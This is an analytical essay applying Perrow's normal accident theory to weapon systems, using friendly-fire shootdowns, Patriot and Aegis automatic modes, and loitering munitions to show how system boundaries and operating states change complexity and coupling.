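A weapon network's score depends on what counts as the system. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow divides a system into four levels. The smallest is a part, such as a valve. Parts that do a job together form a unit, such as a steam generator, and several units form a subsystem, such as the cooling loop with the steam generator and its pumps. The system is the whole plant, and everything beyond it is the environment.

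Perrow uses these levels to separate incidents from accidents. An incident damages only parts or a single unit, even if the plant has to shut down. An accident damages a subsystem or the whole system and disrupts what it produces. The podcast Talking About Organizations gives a simpler distinction, in which an accident leaves the system unusable, while in an incident a shutdown or other remedy saves it.

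Neither version fits weapons without adjustment. Weapons are meant to cause damage, and many destroy themselves when they work. An attack on the wrong target may leave every launcher and radar intact, but it is clearly an accident in the ordinary sense. The simplest solution is to treat hitting only the intended targets as part of a weapon system's intended output, so that a mistaken attack disrupts that output even if no equipment breaks.

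The levels also show why the system boundary matters. Suppose a drone flies into a hill because its autopilot fails. If the drone is the whole system, its loss is an accident. The same crash is only an incident if the system is a battery with six drones, because the battery has lost one unit and can continue.

### One drone, four boundaries

A hypothetical attack by a loitering drone shows how the choice of system boundary changes the score. The drone circles over an assigned area, listens for radar signals on a stored list and dives on the source. It works under supervised autonomy, which here means that the crew that launched it can call it off until the dive begins. On an ordinary day of a war, with no mass launch under way, it destroys a radar belonging to its own side. The radar had moved into the area an hour earlier and was transmitting on a frequency the enemy also used.

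If the system is the drone alone, it consists of the airframe, antenna, software and warhead. These parts share a power supply, but the system is mostly linear because the drone detects a signal, compares it with its list and attacks, in that order. Coupling depends on the phase of flight. While the drone is circling, it can wait or break off. Once it dives, nobody can delay it or choose another method, and the harm follows within seconds. This happens without any failure in the drone, because the signal was on its list.

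**The launch battery.** This boundary adds the crew, the control station, five more drones and the file that sets the search area for all six. An error in the file would misdirect every drone, and the crew know what a drone has detected only from the data it sends back. These two features put the battery near the middle of the complexity axis. Its coupling is loose under these conditions because the crew can recall the drone, keep the others on the ground and load a new file. Launching all six at once would remove much of that slack. An analyst who drew the boundary here would attribute the mistake to an outdated file.

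**The sensor and fire network** adds other radars, aircraft and batteries, along with the software that combines their reports into one picture. The radar's new position might have reached an air defence post but not the drone battery. Two units could report the same mistaken identification and appear to confirm each other, although both got it from one sensor. Smoke from the first strike could then lead another unit to report an enemy attack. The answer to all four complexity questions is yes. Coupling is loose if an officer compares the target with the positions of friendly forces before each attack, because that leaves time to catch the error. It may be tight if software assigns weapons automatically, because there may be no time for that check.

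**Two opposing forces.** The widest boundary adds the enemy, whose shelling may be the reason the radar moved. Each side reacts to the other without knowing its plans, and nobody designed the combined system or can halt it as a whole. The system is very complex, and its coupling depends heavily on alert posture, which can turn a slow exchange of moves into a fast one. Perrow gives some support for a boundary this wide in *Accidents, Normal*, where he writes that an organisational "field", a set of organisations that deal with one another, can also have a system accident. But the organisations in his example were responding to a contaminated building, and none of them was trying to destroy the others. An enemy's deliberate deception is an attack, so only its unintended effects belong in an account of accidents.

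| Boundary | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Drone alone | Mostly linear | Loose while circling, tight in the dive |
| Launch battery | Near the middle | Loose, unless the crew launch all six at once |
| Sensor and fire network | Complex | Loose with a human check, tight with automatic assignment |
| Two opposing forces | Very complex | Varies with alert posture |

The complexity questions are about whether something can happen anywhere in the system, so widening the system's boundary can turn a "no" into a "yes" but will rarely do the reverse. An analyst who wants to call a weapon complex can therefore almost always do so by drawing a large enough boundary. Widening the boundary can either raise or lower coupling, because a larger system may contain both extra people who can stop a mistake and extra links that spread it.

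### Three shootdowns

Three cases in which forces shot down their own side's aircraft show how hard it is to decide what counts as one system. None of them is evidence about autonomous fire, because people fired in the first case and the available accounts suggest that piloted fighters fired in the other two. Accidents with the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems are a better test of automatic modes.

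#### Northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. *Accidents, Normal* mistakenly places the shootdown in northern Iran in 1991. Perrow stresses how little pressure there was to shoot. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The fighters also flew past the helicopters to look at them. According to EurAsian Times, electronic identification failed and the pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24 gunships.

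If the system is one fighter and its missiles, there was no technical failure. If it also includes the pilots, the accident is fairly simple, with a failed electronic check and a visual mistake leading to an attack. The accident is less simple if the system is the whole operation, because the crew of an AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar and directs others, was responsible for both the fighters and the helicopters but did not warn the pilots. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson examines the case one level at a time in *Engineering a Safer World*, from the people controlling the aircraft and weapons to the mission director, the AWACS crew and the higher command.

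Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became an organisational researcher, also combined several levels in his book on the shootdown, and Perrow praised him for it. Snook argued that each group had gradually adapted the official procedures to its own daily work, which he called practical drift. This did little harm while the groups rarely depended on one another, but it became deadly when the fighters met the helicopters and the groups suddenly had to act as one system.

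The operation as a whole is therefore strongly complex, but its coupling is harder to place. It had run for years with plenty of slack, and the pilots could have delayed the attack without any obvious harm. After they fired, nobody could correct the mistake. Snook's main point is that coupling changed during the event, and calling the operation tightly coupled without saying when would miss this.

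Perrow adds that this was one failure in more than 1,000 sorties and that the hundreds of remedial steps that followed were largely irrelevant. Like the record of nuclear false alarms, the low failure rate fits both his theory and high reliability theory.

#### Kuwait, March 2026

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences that fired by mistake. In September, US Congressional Research Service figures still listed the three losses as friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos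 por fogo amigo* (2026).

CENTCOM did not name the weapon. Air Data News summarises press reports that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, one of several fighters defending against drones, fired three missiles and hit all three jets, although "air defences" could suggest a missile battery on the ground. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) traces the claim to a Wall Street Journal article that cited three people familiar with initial reports. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, wrote after mid-June that the claim remained uncorroborated.

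If the reports are right, the narrowest system is one piloted fighter, and the accident may have been one misidentification that led to three shots. That would make it closer to a component failure accident than a system accident. A wider boundary would include whatever should have told the Kuwaiti pilot that the F-15Es were friendly: ground radars, radio links, identification equipment and officers from two countries. The loss of all three jets suggests that no warning reached the shooter in time, but it does not show whether a link failed, someone gave a wrong order or the pilot never asked. Without that information, the network cannot be scored on "shared parts", "feedback" or "indirect information". The coupling was probably tight, because an air defence force under attack by missiles and drones cannot wait long before firing.

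Iranian accounts would extend the boundary further. On state television in June, three men who claimed to be the pilots said they had flown two F-5 fighters below 50 feet (15 metres) and in radio silence to bomb a US camp in Kuwait. According to Binnie, they claimed that the raid confused the Kuwaiti military so much that one of its fighters shot down the F-15s. If that is true, an analysis limited to US and Kuwaiti equipment would omit a major cause. CENTCOM's reference to Iranian aircraft is consistent with a raid of some kind, but the men hid their faces, wore no insignia and had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

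#### Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and US forces had preceded the incident. Two days later, CENTCOM attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that this assessment was preliminary and that a full investigation was under way. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet.

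CENTCOM did not identify the other aircraft or say whether it had a crew. Iran's armed forces said it was another F-16, which would make it a piloted fighter, and neither side mentioned an autonomous weapon. There is too little evidence to place this case on the chart if the system includes more than the two aircraft. CENTCOM's description of a "highly dynamic operating environment" suggests that there was little time, but the phrase is general and gives no length of time for the "fast spread" question.

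The words "incorrect targeting" also imply a narrow system boundary, with the cause in one aircraft. That may prove correct, but Perrow warns in *Accidents, Normal* that investigators usually blame operators first, including airline pilots, because the remedy is then better training and the rest of the system can stay as it is. Investigators who examine only the cockpit will find a component failure almost by definition. To rule out a system accident, they would also have to examine what the pilot's instruments, controllers and orders indicated.

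### A rule for stating the boundary

The analyst should set the system's boundary according to the harm in question, before answering any of the eight questions. The system should include everything that could cause the harm and everyone who could still prevent it in the time available. For a drone that might crash on its own launch crew, that may be little more than the drone and the crew. For a shootdown by friendly forces, the system has to include the shooter, the aircraft at risk and whatever is supposed to inform each about the other. It should also include opposing forces when their reactions could turn one mistake into a larger exchange.

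Designers can reasonably limit the system to the parts they can change when deciding what to repair, but that boundary would leave out allied forces and commanders who can cause or stop an attack. If the evidence covers only part of the system, only that part should be placed on the chart, and the rest should be left unknown.

Each placement also needs an operating state, which consists of the mode of control, the alert posture and the phase of the operation. A complete placement of the hypothetical drone would be: "The launch battery, with its crew, control station and six drones, is near the middle for complexity and loosely coupled in supervised mode on an ordinary day of war, while one drone is circling and the crew can still recall it."

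## Where do automatic modes in air and missile defence fall?

Air and missile defence systems have had automatic modes for decades. Patriot, a land-based US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, has had one since it entered service in 1984. Aegis, the computerised combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, can run automatically in some circumstances. Both systems have shot down aircraft by mistake, but in most of those accidents a person gave the order to fire. The accidents are therefore evidence about the whole network that informs the person giving the order, and only partly about automatic fire.

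### From detection to firing

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with two operators. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) divides the work of such systems into watching the air, deciding what to attack, and controlling the weapon. An engagement begins when the radar detects an object. The computer combines repeated radar returns into a track, a numbered record of the object's position, speed and direction.

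Patriot's software then classifies the track. It compares the track's flight path and point of origin with stored profiles of aircraft and several kinds of missile, and checks whether the track is obeying the orders that govern friendly air traffic. The battery can also send a radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer with a code, which is called identification friend or foe (IFF). If several tracks look hostile, the computer ranks them and assigns launchers. Then the battery fires. Operators can still abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

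Aegis follows the same sequence at sea but leaves more of the classification to people. The ship's computer exchanges tracks with other ships, and a team in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat, works out what each track represents. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) notes that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

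The mode determines which steps need a person. In simplified form:

| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Radar and computer | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
| Classify | People | Computer proposes, people check | Computer |
| Assign a weapon | People | Computer proposes, people check | Computer |
| Fire | A person gives the order | A person approves | Computer, unless a person stops it |

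In Scharre's terms, Patriot is a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic mode and a supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is close to all or nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence what the computer does.

### How much time is left for a person?

Designers wanted an automatic mode because a person has so little time to decide. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a missile flies at 300 metres per second and the radar first detects it 15 km away, 50 seconds before it arrives. The defenders want to hit it at least 3 km out, so they have 40 seconds. Tracking and classification take 10 seconds, preparing the launcher takes 3, and an interceptor that averages 600 metres per second needs 5 to cover the 3 km. That leaves 22 seconds for a person to decide.

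More generally, if R is the distance at which the radar sees the missile, r the closest acceptable point of interception, v the missile's speed, u the interceptor's speed and t the time for tracking and preparation, then:

time for a person = (R − r)/v − r/u − t

The result is very sensitive to the threat:

| Case | Seconds left for a person |
|---|---|
| 300 m/s, seen at 15 km | 22 |
| 300 m/s, seen at 30 km | 72 |
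| 600 m/s, seen at 15 km | 2 |
| 300 m/s, seen at 15 km, with time for a second shot | 7 |

In the last case, the crew needs five seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed, so that interceptor has to leave the launcher 20 seconds after detection. A mass attack also leaves less time for each decision. If four missiles arrive together and one operator has to judge each in turn, the 22 seconds become five and a half per missile. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to approve each step.

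Automatic mode can also leave people less time than the threat would allow. In the first case, the computer could launch 13 seconds after detection, three seconds after it had classified the track. A person could have waited another 19 seconds before ordering a single shot. The missile's speed limits how loose the coupling can be, but people choose how much of the available time to use.

A shortage of seconds is not the whole problem, however. The captain in the first accident below had several minutes.

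### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used, and was flying towards the ship. It did not answer radio warnings. By the Department of Defense's account, Captain Will Rogers had a little under five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. He gave the order to fire, so a human made the decision, relying on a computerised picture.

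The crew wrongly labelled the airliner an F-14 after an operator read a military IFF code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had set the equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and that area did not follow the airliner as it moved. Atmospheric conditions that day may have carried another aircraft's signal to the ship.

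The second error was about altitude: in the last half minute before the order, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. Three others believed the same, and the investigators could not explain why. Bode and Watts point to a change of track number. Aegis had automatically replaced the airliner's original number, 4474, with the one used by the frigate *Sides*. The number 4474 had passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked it up would have seen an aircraft descending.

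If that explanation is right, an aircraft landing on a carrier far from the strait affected what the crew believed about an airliner, a connection no designer had planned. Yet the Department of Defense found that Aegis had "performed as designed" and recorded accurate data. The accident supports Dulac and colleagues' objection that parts can interact unsafely without any of them failing.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that either error was decisive. Without the F-14 label, he argued in his review, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. On this view, tight coupling explains more than complexity does, because Rogers was in a gunfight with an aircraft closing at five or six miles a minute and had no time to settle the ambiguities. But Crowe was judging his own forces, and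 the judgment of the captain of the *Sides* is evidence against his view. The captain had the same track and thought the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study*. His specialists identified the aircraft's civil code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired.

The ship's location also tightened the coupling. Crowe noted that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives a crew extra time, but that operating close to an airfield can take away much of that time.

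### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks a high degree of automation made sense for Safeguard. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles fly in the same airspace and mistakes are much more likely. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

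In 1991, crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles. Officially, it destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report later put the figure below 9 per cent. By then, according to Hawley, the Army had come to trust the automatic mode, and it reduced its crews' training and experience. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of Patriot's 11 engagements brought down friendly aircraft. That is 18 per cent, although the count is small and leaves out all the aircraft that crews correctly ignored.

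The first was a British Tornado on 22 March, and both airmen aboard died. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the IFF query. CENTCOM attributed the silence to a failure in the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

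According to the British inquiry, as quoted by Bode and Watts, the crew had about a minute to decide and launched the missile. A person therefore made the decision, but based it mostly on the computer's output. The inquiry also criticised the software's criteria, which were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. Either failure might have been harmless without the other, because the misclassified Tornado could have identified itself with a working transponder, and the missing signal would have mattered less if the criteria had been better.

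After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

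As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker. There was no missile, and the seeker found a US Navy F-18. The pilot was the third airman to die in the two accidents. The computer fired because a false track, an automatic mode and a change in launcher status coincided, although the officer had not meant to fire at all and nobody had decided to shoot at an aircraft.

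This is the clearest system accident of the four described here. The added safeguard gave a routine order a second meaning, much like the new interactions that Perrow said safety devices can create. A week earlier, a Patriot battery and a US F-16 had also interacted in an unplanned way. The battery locked its radar onto the F-16, whose pilot took the lock for an enemy's and attacked the battery.

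Hawley calls the fratricides normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but his own evidence casts some doubt on that label. He had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything. Similar mistakes had appeared in operational tests. Perrow's definition requires that people try very hard to be safe, and an army that cuts training and ignores warnings does not meet that condition. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a rival explanation for some of these accidents, focusing on how the armed forces buy and develop software.

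The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. This loosened the coupling, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request approval, and Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first brought down its target, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed by about 100 feet. The cruiser carried Aegis and was responsible for defending the carrier's group from air attack. The Houthis in Yemen were attacking the group with drones and cruise missiles.

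The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. It describes several separate failures in the equipment:

- Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft exchange their positions, had degraded for weeks. It was down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times, and had come back a little over two hours before the shots.
- The ship's IFF system failed intermittently and did not always match its identifications to the tracks that ships shared. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know it was malfunctioning.
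- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had a fault of its own.

The crew was also poorly prepared to make up for these faults. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. A shortage of tankers had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The crew took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and many of those on watch did not understand when aircraft would leave and return. The crew was changing shifts as the fighters came back.

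Each source of identification was supposed to back up the others. If IFF failed, Link 16 could show where the friendly aircraft were, and if both failed, the crew could consult the flight plan. That night all three were weak, but the crew believed that the equipment was working and that every friendly aircraft had landed. The fighters appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles. As with the Tornado, a friendly aircraft looked much like an enemy when identification failed, because in either case the crew received no friendly identification.

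The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) adds that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only training, cohesion within the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people did not challenge the decision firmly enough. This explanation is too narrow, because the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and the IFF software problem also affected other ships.

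The timing is good evidence of tight coupling. The two launches came within about a minute of each other. On the carrier, the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the system had marked as a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The mistake spread to a second aircraft much faster than anyone could correct it. As with the *Sides* in 1988, someone else in the network had the correct information, but it did not reach the captain in time.

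### Bode and Watts's study of 28 systems

Four accidents with two American systems are a narrow basis for placing air and missile defence as a whole on Perrow's chart. Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states had used. Eleven were close-in weapons, the last line of defence for a ship or base. Another eleven defended wider areas, and six were mainly for stopping ballistic missiles. The catalogue records how designers automated each system over time, how many targets it can follow and how quickly it can respond.

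In automatic mode, the time from detecting a target to attacking it is reportedly about six seconds for many of the close-in weapons and nine to ten seconds for Russia's longer-range S-400. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate and intervene that quickly, and conclude that human control has become meaningless in some situations. They attribute this to many small upgrades that gradually turned operators into monitors.

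The response times are good evidence that automatic modes are tightly coupled, but they measure how fast the machine is, not how much time the threat allows. In the 50-second example, a computer that needed six seconds instead of 13 would give a human decision-maker seven more seconds. A faster computer leaves the human less time only if it is free to fire as soon as it is ready.

Bode and Watts acknowledge other limits. They relied on public sources, including manufacturers' publicity, and the rules for using these modes are mostly secret. A system may have an automatic mode that its crews seldom switch on. They also chose some systems because these had shot down airliners, so the catalogue cannot be used to estimate how often such accidents happen.

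### A gun and a missile battery

Phalanx, a close-in gun that the US Navy introduced around 1980, has its own radar and can fire automatically at incoming missiles. If its rounds are effective out to 1.5 km, it has five seconds to hit a missile travelling at 300 metres per second. That is even less time than a Patriot battery usually has, but Phalanx has far fewer things that can interact. The table compares the two on the eight questions, assuming automatic mode during a missile attack. The first column covers one gun and its operator, and the second covers a Patriot battery together with its headquarters, data links and nearby friendly aircraft.

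| Question | Point-defence gun | Networked Patriot battery |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parts | No | Yes |
| Feedback | No | Yes |
| Indirect information | Yes | Yes |
| Limited understanding | No | Yes |
| No delay | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed method | Yes | Yes |
| No slack | Yes | No |
| Fast spread | Yes | Yes |

A fault in the gun's radar affects only that gun, whereas a false Patriot track can reach a headquarters and several batteries, as it did on 2 April 2003. The standby order that day also showed how separate controls can interfere with one another. Patriot runs on more than 3.5 million lines of code, which no operator can know in detail. Another launcher can take over from a broken one, which gives the battery some slack but does not prevent a mistaken shot.

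The gun is therefore mostly linear and tightly coupled, in the same quadrant as Perrow's dam. When it fires at the wrong object, people will probably understand why, but too late to stop it. This placement applies to one gun operating alone. Several guns on neighbouring ships, with helicopters and decoys in the air between them, would be more complex.

Disconnecting a missile battery removes shared parts that could spread an error, but also information that could correct it. Two airliner disasters that Bode and Watts examine suggest that disconnection does not make a battery safer. In 2014, a Buk launcher in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people. It was apparently operating without the command vehicle and large radar that normally support it, so its crew probably did not know what they were shooting at. In January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down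 a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176. By the Iranian account, the operator had about ten seconds and tried to get authorisation but could not get through. The British inquiry into the Tornado accident also counted the battery's isolation among the causes.

### A placement for each mode

For the missile systems below, the boundary includes the crew, the headquarters or other ships, the links between them, and any friendly or civil aircraft within range.

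| System and operating state | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, manual, one distant aircraft | Near the middle | Loose |
| Patriot, semi-automatic, one aircraft approaching | Complex | Near the middle |
| Patriot, semi-automatic, ballistic missiles or a mass attack | Complex | Tight |
| Patriot, automatic, launchers ready | Complex | Tight |
| Aegis in a naval group, captain orders each shot, under attack | Complex | Tight |
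| Point-defence gun alone, automatic, under attack | Mostly linear | Tight |

The manual and semi-automatic rows are the least certain, because the accidents happened in war and there is no comparable record of uneventful days. The Aegis row rests on two accidents 36 years apart, and in both a person gave the order to fire. Keeping the final decision with a person does not make a network linear if that person depends on shared tracks and automatic numbering, and it does not loosen the coupling much when the crew is under attack. Alert posture can also move any of these systems on the chart by changing who may fire.

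Crews and designers can move a system on Perrow's chart without changing its mode. Engagement criteria, the rules for what counts as a target, mainly affect complexity. If Patriot's criteria had covered only the anti-radiation missiles that Iraq was thought to have, a Tornado could have resembled one in fewer ways. But very precise criteria can miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or arrives from another angle.

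Protected zones can affect both complexity and coupling. A zone that follows the routes of airliners and returning fighters keeps them apart from the weapon, but the separation fails if the routes change and the crew doesn't hear about it. An attacker can also hide in an air corridor, as Crowe pointed out. A limit on firing distance loosens coupling. In the 50-second example, suppose the computer may fire only once the missile is within 9 km. The earliest launch then moves from 13 to 20 seconds after detection. The crew has ten seconds to veto the shot instead of three, and there is still time for a second interceptor if the first misses.

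Shared tracks are harder to judge. Like a direct link from a radar to a launcher, they add complexity and can tighten coupling. But the *Sides* and the *Truman* both had information that could have prevented a mistaken shot. A link adds slack only if it can carry doubts about a target as fast as it carries the target's track, and if those doubts are enough to stop a launch.

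## Where do loitering munitions and search-and-strike drones fall?

A Patriot battery waits for aircraft and missiles to come within range, whereas a loitering munition, like the hypothetical drone that hit a friendly radar, circles in search of a target and destroys itself when it attacks. A search-and-strike drone releases its weapons, so it can attack several times and return to base. People largely decide before launch how far such a weapon may search, for how long and for what. A weapon with the same sensor can therefore fall in different places on Perrow's chart from one mission to the next. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make the related point that the context and limits of a military AI system's use usually matter more than the system itself in deciding whether that use is acceptable.

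### Four ways to hunt a radar

Scharre compared four weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. Two are real, the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy loitering munition. The other two are hypothetical drones that return to base.

| Weapon | Time in the air | What a person decides | Most wrong hits before anyone can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | To fire at a particular known or likely radar | One |
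| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | To attack whatever radar it finds in a wide area | One |
| Semi-autonomous drone | Long enough to search a wide area | Whether to attack each target, using data the drone sends back | One |
| Fully autonomous drone | 8 to 24 hours | To send the drone to a wide area | One for every missile on board |

If its software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, a HARM can hit only those in its narrow field of view during a short flight. A Harpy with the same fault has hours to come across one. Its crew can stop launching Harpies but may be unable to recall those already in the air. A Harpy crew also knows less at launch. It can only judge whether attacking radars in the area is acceptable in general, while a HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar is in a town.

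Scharre distinguishes these weapons by their damage potential, the amount of damage a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the warhead, the kind of target, the time until correction, the speed of attacks, the amount of ammunition and the weapon's reach. He adds that armed forces should consider the combined damage potential of all weapons of one type in use at once, because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them. Thousands of people, by contrast, are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time.

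Damage potential is easy to confuse with Perrow's axes because it overlaps with both. The speed of attacks and the time until correction are part of coupling, and shared software adds complexity because it is a common-mode connection. The warhead, ammunition and reach affect only how much harm the weapon can do.

Perrow's chart alone is a poor way to rank these weapons by damage potential. The HARM and the Harpy are both mostly linear, and both are tightly coupled after launch if nobody can recall the Harpy. They are therefore close together on the chart, although the Harpy can do much more damage. The semi-autonomous drone is probably more complex than either because it adds a radio link and distant controllers, but its damage potential is about as limited as the HARM's.

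### How many false matches?

A simple calculation isolates the part of damage potential that comes from searching. It estimates exposure, meaning how often a weapon is likely to mistake a wrong object for its target:

expected false matches = area searched × lookalikes per square kilometre × chance of a wrong match

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one lookalike per 50 square kilometres and that the software wrongly accepts a lookalike 5 per cent of the time.

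| Area searched | Lookalikes in it, on average | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 square km | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 500 square km | 10 | 0.5 | 39% |

The last column is 1 − e^(−expected false matches). This formula assumes that the lookalikes are scattered at random, that errors are independent, and that the weapon searches the whole area without finding a real target.

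A larger area takes longer to search. A munition that flies at 100 km an hour and scans a strip 2 km wide covers 200 square km in an hour, so the larger search takes two and a half hours and the smaller one 36 seconds. The target class can matter even more. If the weapon looks for vehicles instead of radars and there are two lookalikes per square kilometre, the larger search produces 50 false matches, and even the smaller one has an 18 per cent chance of at least one.

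Extra warheads change the worst case more than the average. In the original 500 square km, a munition with one warhead makes 0.39 wrong attacks on average and can't make more than one. A drone with four missiles averages 0.50, but it has a 9 per cent chance of making two or more.

A crew can recall a weapon before or after an attack. If they see each match before the weapon attacks and catch four mistakes out of five, the expected number of wrong attacks falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the chance of at least one falls from 39 to about 10 per cent. If they find out only after the first wrong attack and then order the drone home, the chance of at least one stays at 39 per cent, but they prevent a second. Recall after an attack is no use for a single munition, which has already destroyed itself.

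The weakest part of the example is its assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the 5 per cent is the chance of an error in the target file, and that a bad file makes every lookalike match. The expected number of false matches is still 0.5, but now 95 flights in 100 go well, and on each of the other five a drone with four missiles will probably fire all of them at wrong objects. Because the common-mode connection doesn't change the average, a low figure for exposure does not show that a system is linear.

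### Which settings move the weapon?

The settings below apply to a system made up of the weapons, their crew, the target file and whatever is inside the search area.

| Setting | Complexity | Coupling | Size of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger area | Higher if it contains units or traffic the crew do not know about | No direct change | More false matches |
| Longer search | Higher as the crew's information goes out of date | No direct change | More false matches |
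| Broader target class | Higher if the crew cannot tell what will match | No direct change | More false matches |
| Ability to recall | Little change | Looser | Fewer wrong attacks |
| More weapons | Higher if they share a file, software or data | Tighter if the crew launch them together | More warheads |
| Link to a person who approves attacks | Slightly higher, with more parts to interact | Looser if the person has time and a clear picture | Fewer wrong attacks |

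Limits on area, time and target class mainly reduce exposure. They reduce complexity only when they keep out something the crew had not foreseen. The friendly radar in the earlier example had moved into the search area an hour before the attack. If the crew had launched the munition with current information on friendly positions and a 30-minute limit, the radar would already have been in the area at launch, and they could have accounted for it.

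These limits also work without a radio link, which makes them attractive where jamming is common. But the crew need to know roughly where the target is, and a loitering munition is most useful when they do not. A Harpy with a tight limit on area works much like a slow HARM.

### What drones in Ukraine do after launch

Most of the self-guided drones that Russia and Ukraine use in large numbers leave the choice of target to a person. The drone takes over for the last stretch. Wood and colleagues call this last-mile targeting and distinguish it from autonomy throughout an engagement. Both sides have fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves, but McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield.

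*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes what Ukrainian drones could do in early 2025. They could lock on to a target from about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions, but people still made the decision to attack. Self-guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. However, "success" could mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target, so a successful strike could still harm other people nearby.

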